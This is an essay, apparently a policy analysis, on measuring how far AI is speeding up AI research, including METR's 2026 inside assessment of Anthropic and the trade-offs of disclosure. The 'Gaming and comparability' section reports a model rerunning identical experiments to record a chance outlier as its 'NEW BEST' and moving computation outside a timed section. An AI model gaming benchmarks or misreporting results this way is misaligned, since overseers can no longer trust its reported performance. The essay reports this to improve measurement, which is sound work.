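How staff uplift converts into AI progress is also disputed. On Redwood Research's numbers, AI progress would double at an uplift of about 5.3. Anthropic estimated that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or about 40. Kwa noted in July that Anthropic's method wasn't public. Even with a precise figure for staff uplift, readers would therefore have to guess its effect on progress.

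### Gaming and comparability

A measure can also become less reliable once people have a reason to raise it. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines of code they write. If managers began to do so, agents could sharply raise the figure by filling the codebase with long comments and unnecessary tests.

A company might also understate its use of AI for fear of government intervention, as Chan and colleagues point out. If a law imposed extra duties once AI wrote 90% of a company's code, a company at 92% could drop below the threshold just by counting every line a person had touched as human-written. It might still quote the higher figure to investors and recruits.

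AI models can distort the numbers even if no one at the company wants them to. When an Anthropic user asked Mythos Preview to speed up a program, it ran about 160 further experiments, most of them on identical code, to get a faster time by chance. It then recorded an outlier as its "NEW BEST". In a separate test of how much it could speed up model training, it moved the relevant calculation outside the timed section. Anthropic caught this and excluded the affected runs, but a company that lets agents measure its research efficiency would have to check for the same tricks.

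Companies can report honestly and still publish figures that nobody can compare. One company may ask its staff about speed and another about value. If both employed people like those in METR's survey, the first would report an uplift of 3 and the second something between 1.4 and 2. Safety policies also use different measures. Anthropic's threshold is based on how fast AI progresses, while OpenAI's is based on whether a model's impact would be "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". A company could cross one threshold without crossing the other.

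Comparisons over time are unreliable even within one company. *When AI builds itself* gives the baseline for the eightfold increase as 2024 in one place and as 2021 to 2025 in another. Output was already climbing in 2025, so including that year would raise the baseline, and an eightfold increase would then mean a larger rise in output.

Anthropic's surveys show how misleading a change in method can be. For Opus 4.6, five of 16 employees first answered above the lowest option, but after follow-up conversations Anthropic reported no answers above it. For Mythos Preview, one of 18 people surveyed thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to with three months of further work. Anthropic held no follow-up conversations this time, though it suspected they would lower these numbers too.

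Concern did not increase in the first answers, where it went from five of 16 people to five of 18. But an outsider who compared the reported results would see an apparent jump from nobody to five.

### What imperfect figures can still show

An early warning needs only a reliable sign that uplift is changing, not its exact level. Suppose staff always report twice the true figure. If the true uplift goes from 1.5 to 3, they will report 3 and then 6, and the survey will still correctly show that it has doubled. Errors of this kind cancel out as long as the company keeps asking similar people the same question.

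Anthropic already has some measures that work this way. For example, it gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic warns against reading 52 as a real-world speed-up, since the result depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. The comparison between models is still fair because the task stayed the same.

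Another of its tests comes closer to measuring judgement. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would do next. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Since Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, these numbers don't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. When the researchers had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. But a rising score on a fixed set of cases is still a sign of improvement, provided that the judge, which is also Claude, stays the same.

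The series on merged code would have given a useful early warning. It more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026, and a report 30 days after the quarter ended would have come out more than a month before Anthropic's essay. But readers could easily have attributed the whole rise to Mythos Preview, which staff had for only the last 36 days of the quarter. If output had stayed at 2.5 times the old level until then, it would have had to average nearly 11 times the old level over those 36 days to produce the quarter's figure, well above the 8 times of the following quarter. Something else, such as Opus 4.6 or new working habits, probably explains part of the rise.

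Some errors also grow as AI improves, and these don't cancel. Better agents may produce more code that nobody needs, and staff may come to trust them too much or too little. Using several metrics helps only if their errors have different causes. Survey results, lines of code and spending on agents could all rise because staff enjoy using AI, so increases in all three would be weaker evidence of acceleration than they seem. Compute efficiency doesn't depend on whether staff enjoy using AI. If it also starts improving faster, a real acceleration is much more likely, although a larger training budget could still be part of the cause.

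Outside organisations could make the surveys more consistent. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies hire them to collect data under a standard protocol, and Redwood Research would like third parties to question staff at every company. Redwood Research prefers to ask employees who understand the different meanings of uplift, even if they aren't typical, while METR would start with managers and researchers who study productivity. For a warning, surveying the same kinds of people each time probably matters more than which kinds are chosen. METR wants to survey the same participants repeatedly, which would also show whether their forecasts came true. In its 2026 survey, the median respondent put AI's effect on the value of their work at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

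Companies will sometimes have good reasons to change a question or a definition. They should then publish the old and new versions side by side for at least one period, so that readers can tell a change in the method from a change in the research.

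## What inside access to Anthropic showed in 2026

Companies report these figures themselves, and outsiders can rarely check them. The main exception is Anthropic, where METR spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying unpublished data and interviewing staff. Comparing METR's findings with the public record for the same months is the best test so far of whether internal data give an earlier warning.

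### The August risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, assessed the models the company had on 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2", the acceleration threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic added that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE. A security writer's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that models had scored close to the maximum on the company's best tests of research tasks, so the tests could no longer show whether the speed-up had reached the threshold.

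METR read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

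"Not yet by a factor of 2" is true of both a 1.2-fold and a 1.97-fold speedup, but a year's worth of progress at the old rate takes ten months at 1.2 and about six at 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which seems right. Anthropic had the number by mid-August, and someone looking for an early warning needed it.

The public version did give some numbers for Model 2, the model that Anthropic kept for its own use. On AECI, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. Its lead was much larger on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, where it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic didn't give Model 2 many of the general skills it would need as a product. If he is right, a general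 index understates how much an internal model can help with research, and a company that reports its internal lead should also include scores on research tasks.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its assessment on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staffing at about two and a half full-time people, so the project took roughly half a person-year. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Claude, mostly for data analysis.

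*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which is longer than anything a company has published. The list includes measurements from pretraining (the first stage of training, on huge amounts of text) and reinforcement learning, the computing power spent in each area, scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI sped up its work, and forecasts of a future model's performance. METR also learned the date each model became available to most employees, so it could place models that Anthropic never launched on the same timeline as the public ones.

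But METR did not test the unreleased models. According to Brinsa, it neither requested nor received access to them, and relied on records and interviews instead. It did run a few tests of its own on Claude Mythos 5.1, which was about to launch. For that evaluation, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and ten business days of access to the model. For Model 2 and its successors, METR had to trust Anthropic's scores. If Anthropic had tested those models under more favourable conditions than its public models, METR might have struggled to notice.

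Anthropic could also decline individual requests, although the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions.

### How much faster the models were improving

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. Most of the team reached this conclusion, and METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

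The evidence that METR could publish comes mainly from AECI. Like Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, AECI gives high scores to models that do well on tests where other models do poorly. METR plotted the scores over time and compared how fast they rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
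| AECI scores under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its earlier rate, making in one year the progress that would previously have taken nearly two. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of short posts on LessWrong, puts the later trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15.

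The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score but not METR's choice of which models to include. The wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, comes from changing the assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. This assumption matters because AECI has no natural unit. Going from 150 to 155 is as big an improvement as going from 155 to 160 only if the calculation has spaced the hard tasks correctly. If those tasks are closer together in difficulty than the calculation assumes, a model can gain points quickly without improving much. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so AECI alone can't rule out a speed-up of only 10%.

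METR's overall judgement also drew on other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of it, so outsiders can't check why METR settled on about 2 instead of, say, 1.5. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

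The pace of AI progress can nearly double without help from AI systems doing research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration of 90% in its index, starting in April 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so its estimate of a twofold speed-up is on top of that acceleration. The earlier acceleration is a good reason not to assume that AI caused the later one.

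METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as another cause of the speed-up. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. METR called this subjective estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about the causes. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

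If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would make it 1.8 times as fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, put AI's contribution at 1.7, close to the 1.74 (2^0.8) that results if the different causes multiply. METR's wider range leaves the figure much less certain. With the same 80% share, AI made progress 1.24 times as fast if the overall speed was 1.3, and 2.6 times as fast if it was 3.

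Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate for their own work. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, they rated how much the best internal model sped them up, and the October average was about 12x. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

The polls and METR's estimate can both be right because they measure different things. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, explains how they relate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes partly from better software and partly from more computing power for training. If the two normally contribute equally and computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast, because the average of 1 and 3 is 2.

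Improving software takes chips as well as researchers' labour. Cotra assumes that output rises with the square root of labour (an elasticity of 1), so making software improve two to three times as fast requires four to nine times the labour. She raises this to about 10 times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Cotra's estimate of 10 is close to the 12 in the polls, but she calls it very uncertain, and other ways of converting uplift into progress give quite different answers. Under Redwood Research's rule, an uplift of only 5.3 would double the speed of progress, and an uplift of 12 would almost triple it. Anthropic's earlier estimate implied that doubling would take an uplift of about 40, far more than 12. The poll result is therefore consistent with progress having doubled in speed, but also with a much smaller or larger acceleration.

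*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This counts against the prediction that a chip shortage would soon hold research back. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so sceptics cannot examine it.

### Whether the internal data showed it first

Public industry-wide data showed no clear change during the summer. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Its data ran to August 2026, by which time Anthropic's private estimate was close to 2.

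A later update didn't change the picture much. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported on 23 October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166, matching Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first. Claude Fable 5 had set the record in June with 162.5. If the record rose from there at 14 points a year, it would reach about 166 in early September, when OpenAI announced Astra. A top score slightly above 166 would therefore still be roughly on the earlier trend.

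But an industry-wide record can hide a speed-up at one company. Epoch AI publishes the score of every model, so anyone can calculate the trend for Anthropic's public models alone. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, their scores rose 20.4 points, or 12.9 a year. The table shows how the pace since Sonnet 4.5 would have looked at each later launch of a leading Claude model.

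| Model | Release | Score | Points a year since Sonnet 4.5 | Compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 150.0 | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.0 | 22.8 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 155.9 | 16.5 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 157.7 | 16.4 | 1.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 22.4 | 1.7 |
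| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 161.6 | 18.0 | 1.4 |

An outsider could have suspected a speed-up at Anthropic before the August report, but could not have been confident of it, because the ratio fell from 1.8 to 1.3 between February and April and then jumped in June. Each ratio also depends on only two uncertain scores. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which could put the June ratio anywhere from 1.4 to 2.1. Epoch AI may also have revised some scores since the launches.

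The internal scores made a lasting speed-up more believable, but they weren't the first evidence of it. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at the public models on METR's AECI graph can still argue that there was a single jump with Mythos Preview and no other change. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the steeper line. The estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7, in a system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, to 1.9 once METR's graph added the newer internal models, which is a small change next to a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

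The unreleased models also weren't very far ahead of public ones. On the same graph, dprkay noticed that Model 2 and an early version of another unreleased model, Model 3, have the same dates as public models but score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. That lead is about three weeks of progress at the new rate. It would have been over five weeks at the old rate, because the same lead in points represents less time when progress is faster.

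Outside forecasters' reaction is better evidence that the inside information was new. On 16 August, two days after the Risk Report, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. Even their most aggressive forecasting model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. After METR's assessment, they estimated that the speedup had already reached 1.7. They and their co-authors now all expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, and named METR's findings as the main reason.

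The forecasters follow the public record for a living, yet METR's judgement surprised them. They may be partly at fault. Mowshowitz was surprised that anyone was surprised, because the system card for Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more about six weeks earlier. The forecasters were also responding to METR's judgement, which they trusted, rather than to the internal data, most of which they couldn't see, so a table of figures from Anthropic might have moved them less.

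### How much warning outsiders could have had

The time gained depends on which public signal one compares with the internal data.

| Internal signal | Public signal | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model reaches a given AECI score | Public models reach the same score | about 3 weeks |
| Anthropic privately estimates almost 2 (14 August) | The Opus 5.5 system card gives at least 1.5 (late September) | about 6 weeks |
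| Anthropic privately estimates almost 2 (14 August) | METR publishes its estimate of about 2 (5 November) | 12 weeks |
| Anthropic privately estimates almost 2 (14 August) | Epoch AI's industry-wide trend clearly bends | at least 10 weeks, with no clear bend by 23 October |
| Anthropic privately estimates almost 2 (14 August) | Epoch AI's scores for public Claude models suggest a speed-up (June) | none |

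If Anthropic had published its private estimate in August, outsiders would probably have known about the speed-up six to twelve weeks sooner. A report issued promptly after the 15 July cut-off could have given them up to another month. Six weeks is the fairer estimate of the gain over today's release-based reporting, because the Opus 5.5 system card was a launch document and gave a fairly informative number without any new rule.

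All of this is uncertain. Nobody outside Anthropic knows when the company first calculated a figure close to 2, and if it did so in May, the time lost was much longer. Public scores already showed signs of the change in June. If the true acceleration was 1.3, an early report of "almost 2" would have been partly a false alarm.

The order of events also counts against the idea that heavy internal use comes before faster progress. Progress sped up around October 2025, but METR thinks AI was not yet the main cause. A report on internal use that autumn might therefore have given no warning of the speedup. A report a few months later could have been more useful. Anthropic's merged code per engineer more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026, which would have given someone reading about it in April a reason to expect the faster pace to last. At that time, Anthropic itself was attributing the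 jump to human research.

By October, staff were describing early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training. Neither AECI nor the polls measure autonomy, so a quarterly report would need something like the list of what agents may do without approval.

### Other explanations for the rise

Anthropic may have had a slow period before late 2025, which would make an ordinary recovery look like an acceleration. Epoch AI's scores support this. In February 2024, Claude 3 Opus was level with the best model from any company, but by the end of September 2025, Sonnet 4.5 was 3.1 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5. If Anthropic had kept up with the leaders over those 19 months, it would have reached 150.0. Its baseline would have been 14.8 points a year instead of 12.9, and its later models would have gained fewer points from the higher starting score. The ratio for Fable 5 would fall from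 1.7 to 1.2, and the ratio for Opus 5 from 1.4 to 1.0. A slow period could explain most or all of the acceleration in the public scores, though this calculation leaves out the unreleased models.

Another possibility is a single jump with Mythos Preview. That model scored about 8 points above Opus 4.6 on AECI. Normal progress over the two months between the announcements would explain between 2 and 3 of those points, which leaves 5 or 6 for the jump. The old rate of 15 points a year plus the jump would have given Anthropic about 20 or 21 points between October 2025 and October 2026, compared with 29 at the faster rate. The jump explains a large part of the difference between the old and faster rates, but some acceleration remains. dprkay found that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data quite well.

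The jump itself is also disputed. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, noted that Mythos Preview was far above trend on AECI but reportedly on trend when someone converted its score to Epoch AI's scale. A commenter replied that both versions use the same scores from Anthropic. If so, the disagreement is about how to convert between scales, the same problem that widened METR's range to between 1.1 and 2.9.

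Benchmark scores can also rise because a company trains its models on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. If Anthropic began doing more of this in late 2025, AECI would show an acceleration that the company's researchers would not notice in their work. The unreleased models are some evidence against this, since a company has less reason to raise the scores of a model it doesn't plan to sell. But reinforcement learning works best on tasks with checkable answers, and benchmarks consist mostly of such tasks, so scores could rise faster than general ability even if nobody was trying to raise them. Lorica makes a similar point about how far METR's finding applies to complex real-world work.

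METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included all developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the other companies' scores distort the comparison and 1.9 could still be right. METR did not settle which explanation was correct. Outsiders who want a single number from the published evidence should probably give 1.4 a good deal of weight.

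Two weeks later, METR published separate evidence from public models. Kinniment and colleagues found that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly. The evidence for the general direction therefore doesn't depend on Anthropic's private data, but estimates of the size of the speed-up and of AI's share in it still do.

### Other companies

METR's figure of 1.4 applies only to Anthropic, the one company METR had inside access to. Nobody has published a comparable assessment of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, whose unreleased models, computing budgets and staff surveys could show a larger acceleration than Anthropic's, or none.

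Part of Anthropic's gain came from overtaking its competitors. Between September 2025 and June 2026, its best public model went from 3.1 points behind the leader on Epoch AI's index to 0.8 points ahead of the next best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. That accounts for about 4 of the 15.6 points Anthropic gained. A company that is catching up can learn from what has worked elsewhere, but not every company can be catching up at once. Even if every company reported moving twice as fast as in its own slow period, the industry as a whole could have sped up by much less.

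The warning time could also differ between companies. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back for six weeks and Model 2 altogether. If a company launched every model within days of finishing it, its internal scores would add little to its public ones. Its records of use would be more valuable, because they would help show what caused any gains in capability. OpenAI already publishes how much work its agents do, but without a baseline for its internal progress, nobody outside the company can tell whether its research has sped up as much as Anthropic's.

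## The confidentiality objection and who should see the reports

Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers. Any AI company could say the same about figures on its internal use of its own models. People who want those figures as an early warning therefore have to decide how much detail they need and who should receive it.

### What companies fear from disclosure

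Know-how is the most valuable thing a company could give away. Suppose it has tried AI agents on 20 kinds of research work and found that they save a lot of time on three. Finding that out may have taken months and a great deal of computing power. A competitor who read the results could start with those three and skip the rest.

Figures that don't describe methods can still reveal strategy. Charnock and colleagues warn that competitors could infer a company's research priorities from how it divides its computing power, and could learn of a new training run well before the release. If the share going to training jumped from 30% to 60% in one quarter, competitors could guess that a big launch was coming and rush out their own model. A report on the internal lead would also reveal that an unreleased model exists, which companies often prefer to keep secret.

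Foreign companies and criminals could read public reports too. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues add that details of a company's safeguards could help attackers or a misaligned model get round them. The Institute for Progress wants the United States to extend its lead in AI so that it has more time to manage the risks of automated research. A report that taught foreign companies how to automate their own research would shorten that lead.

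Companies can also argue that disclosure would make AI development more dangerous. Charnock and colleagues point out that if one company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal use, others might feel compelled to speed up their own automation. An older forum post, *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, considers a similar trade-off but concludes that sharing information about what language models and agents can do significantly reduces the risks from powerful AI, even if it attracts more investment. However, the post is mainly about test results and the strengths and weaknesses of existing systems, so it is a much better argument for publishing an internal model's scores than for publishing a company's methods for speeding up research.

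Disclosure duties may also discourage companies from looking for risks, a concern that METR raised in June 2025. A company that never studies how many of its agents' mistakes get past reviewers has no embarrassing number to report. This is less of a problem for spending on internal inference, which a company has to track to run its business, than for staff surveys and studies of missed errors, which it can skip. A rule could require specific measurements in advance, but it would be much harder to require companies to investigate dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

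Some of the reluctance is about reputation. Charnock and colleagues note that a company could attract scrutiny by admitting that its models work with little human oversight. They concede that summaries can limit public embarrassment but can't stop a regulator from worrying about the practice. The risk of worrying a regulator is a poor reason for secrecy, since reporting is partly meant to let regulators find such practices.

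### The redactions in METR's assessment

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment. In return, METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. METR could also share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

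One of the missing pieces was the analysis of bottlenecks, which would have helped readers judge whether the acceleration would continue. Anthropic told METR that it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended this on X. According to Brinsa, citing an Associated Press report, McCandlish conceded that outsiders would find it harder to verify METR's work with so much missing, but he considered the details valuable business information that could also help competitors speed up their own research. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

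Anthropic's reason for redacting includes two motives, protecting its business and not speeding up a race, and the same redaction can serve both. A redaction could also hide a number that is merely embarrassing, and readers would see the same gap. METR's right to say which findings rested on hidden evidence limits this problem, because Anthropic could not quietly remove the basis for a conclusion. But readers still couldn't tell whether a particular redaction was justified.

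Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions, but accepted them if there would otherwise have been no report. That seems right for a single voluntary study, but it would be less satisfactory as a permanent arrangement, because readers would have to trust the same evaluator every quarter without being able to check its judgement.

The number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a company has been. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the three METR reviewers had seen only the company's internal Risk Report and described their work as relatively lightweight. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February report, also lists no specific redactions that Anthropic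 asked METR to comment on. The February report nevertheless relied heavily on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's internal tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. The November assessment has the most visible gaps partly because METR had seen much more.

Anthropic could make its redactions easier to accept by agreeing to lift them after a fixed time, such as a year. If AI research keeps moving this fast, a method from October 2026 will probably be little use to a competitor by October 2027. The evidence would come too late to serve as a warning, but readers could check whether METR had interpreted it well, and would then know how much to trust the next assessment.

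### How much competitors already know

Advocates of disclosure can reply that Anthropic's main competitors already know most of this. They build similar models, sell similar coding agents and hire from one another.

The reply is convincing for general information about use. Charnock and colleagues point out that a broad summary of what internal models do would add only slightly to what companies already announce. Anthropic has disclosed that staff widely used Mythos Preview in the later stages of its development, and OpenAI publishes how many workdays of effort its agents contribute. Chan and colleagues think outside organisations could already begin to use public sources to estimate how companies divide their computing power. A competitor with its own data centres can surely do this better than a nonprofit can, so keeping such figures secret mostly leaves the public and the government less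 informed than competitors.

The reply fails for research methods. Competitors know that Anthropic's researchers use agents, but they may not know which experiments the agents do well, or which ideas Anthropic tried and abandoned. Knowing which ideas failed is especially valuable, because companies seldom disclose them and ruling each one out takes computing power. The reply is also weaker for companies further from the frontier, and for foreign companies that have hired nobody from Anthropic.

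Even the size of the acceleration was not widely known. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who follows the subject closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. It isn't clear whether researchers at OpenAI or Google DeepMind had a better idea of what was happening at Anthropic.

Yet Anthropic let METR publish its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast, mostly because of AI. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the estimate to a general audience the same day. It was about as likely to provoke a race as any figure on internal use could be. Anthropic therefore can't easily argue that a general trend in internal use is too provocative to publish, though it can still argue that its methods should stay secret.

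### What a less detailed figure would still show

Some figures, such as how a company divides its computing power, fall between a general trend and a method. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing sensitive information after a short delay, or replacing exact numbers with broad or normalised summaries. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect figures confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals. All of these options protect the company, but they differ a lot in how much early warning they preserve.

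Internal inference includes running the agents a company's researchers use. Suppose it takes up 11% of the company's computing power in January, 12% in February, 14% in March, 17% in April, 21% in May and 24% in June. That share has more than doubled in five months, which is the kind of change an early warning should catch.

| What the company publishes | What outsiders know by the end of July | What they are missing |
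|---|---|---|
| Exact monthly figures | 11%, 12%, 14%, 17%, 21%, 24% | Nothing |
| Exact figures, six months late | 11% in January | The whole rise |
| A broad range | 10–25% in every month | The whole rise |
| A range whose top is twice its bottom | 10–20% until April, then 20–40% | The exact pace |
| An index with January as 100 | 100, 109, 127, 155, 191, 218 | The actual share |
| An average of three companies | A rise from 11% to about 15%, if the other two stay at 11% | Which company changed |

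Delayed reports eventually give outsiders all the information, but the delay is most harmful when they most need it. If OpenAI had published its share of internal coding inference six months late, outsiders would have seen the starting figure when the current figure was already 100 times as large.

Shorter delays also matter. Holding back a quarterly report for another 90 days would raise the average age of a change from 75 days to 165. A company improving its models at twice the old rate would make as much progress in 165 days as it used to make in about 11 months.

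A company could instead withhold a figure only until it launches the model concerned. This would have delayed the figure for Mythos Preview by six weeks, which is tolerable, but it could delay the figure for Model 2 forever, since that model may never launch. Any permitted delay therefore also needs a fixed end date.

How much information is lost by reporting ranges depends almost entirely on where the boundaries are. A range of 10–25% hides the whole rise in the example. If the top of every range is twice the bottom, a doubling always moves the company into a new range. These ranges have to start very low, though, because a lowest range of "under 5%" would hide a hundredfold rise from 0.04% to 4%, and OpenAI's share may well have started that small.

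The index shows how fast the share is growing without revealing the share itself. A company whose share rose from 0.11% to 0.24% would publish roughly the same index as one whose share rose from 11% to 24%, so outsiders couldn't tell whether agents were taking over the research or had barely started. They would still see that the share was growing quickly, which is most of what they need for an early warning. Charnock and colleagues think summaries like this are feasible because Anthropic already tracks a measure it calls "raw compute scaleup".

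If a company reports its usage as an index and a single exact figure leaks, competitors can work out all the others. The company could also hide a steep rise by choosing a new starting month, which would reset the index to 100, so the rule would have to fix the starting month.

With so few leading companies, reporting only an industry-wide average would lose much of the warning and provide little secrecy. The average protects companies least from one another, although it looks like their safest option. Suppose the three companies in the table have equal computing power. Their shares in June add up to 46 percentage points, so a company at 11% can subtract its own share and find that the other two average 17.5%. If only two companies took part, each could calculate the other's share exactly. Meanwhile, the public would see a modest rise and not know that one company had more than doubled its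 share.

Of these options, an index published without extra delay seems best for the public, perhaps with the actual share given as a range once a year. Competitors would learn from the index that a company was relying more on its own models, but not what the models were doing.

### Who could check the figures and act on them

Companies could still give exact figures to someone who keeps them confidential. Possible recipients differ in whether they can verify the figures and in what they can do in response.

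| Recipient | Who can check the figures | Who can withhold them | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Almost nobody, except by comparing them with other public evidence | The company | Voters, customers and researchers, through pressure |
| A government body | Its own staff, if they have the skills and the right to inspect records | The company, unless a law requires the figures; the government body, from the public | The government, within its legal powers |
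| Outside assessors with inside access | The assessors | The company, by declining requests or redacting findings | Only the company, unless the assessors' warnings move someone else |
| Courts and legislatures | Investigators and expert witnesses | The company, only by contesting the order; a court can also seal documents | Judges within a case; legislators by passing laws |

The Institute for Progress wants companies and industry bodies to share trends in research automation publicly but voluntarily, while Congress would require transparency about risk management and incidents. A voluntary system fits one of the institute's tests for near-term policy, which is to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused. It is also quick to set up because it needs no new law.

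It fits less well with another of the institute's tests, that policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. If only one company publishes its figures, its competitors learn from them without revealing their own. An industry body could reduce this unfairness by having all its members publish on the same day. But any member could still stop publishing when its figures became alarming, which is when outsiders would need them. If a company stopped after eight regular reports, that would be some warning, but a vague one that the company could easily explain away.

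Public figures have an advantage over confidential ones because anyone can compare them with an earlier statement or point out that a definition has changed. But the public can't see the records behind them, so the published index might look normal even if a company left half its agents out of the count.

A government body could receive exact figures from every company and compare them. Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reporting to governments and name four promising metrics: the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI systems subvert their developers' control, the division of computing power, and the capital share. Charnock and colleagues would also use private reports, or confidentiality agreements with third parties, for figures that a company can't summarise or that might intensify a race.

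A government body that receives these figures also needs people who can check them, which requires knowing how a company could shift work between "training" and "internal inference". People with that knowledge can earn far more at the companies. The Institute for Progress proposes a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that works with AI companies, and wants it to advise senior officials directly. Without that direct access, a warning could go no further than specialists who have no power to respond.

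Confidential reporting also makes it hard to hold the government to account. If officials received the figures in the example and did nothing, nobody outside would know there had been a warning. The government might even welcome the acceleration, for economic or military reasons. The government body could publish an index for each company based on the exact figures it receives. The public would then know roughly when officials learned of a change, and the companies would keep their detailed numbers private.

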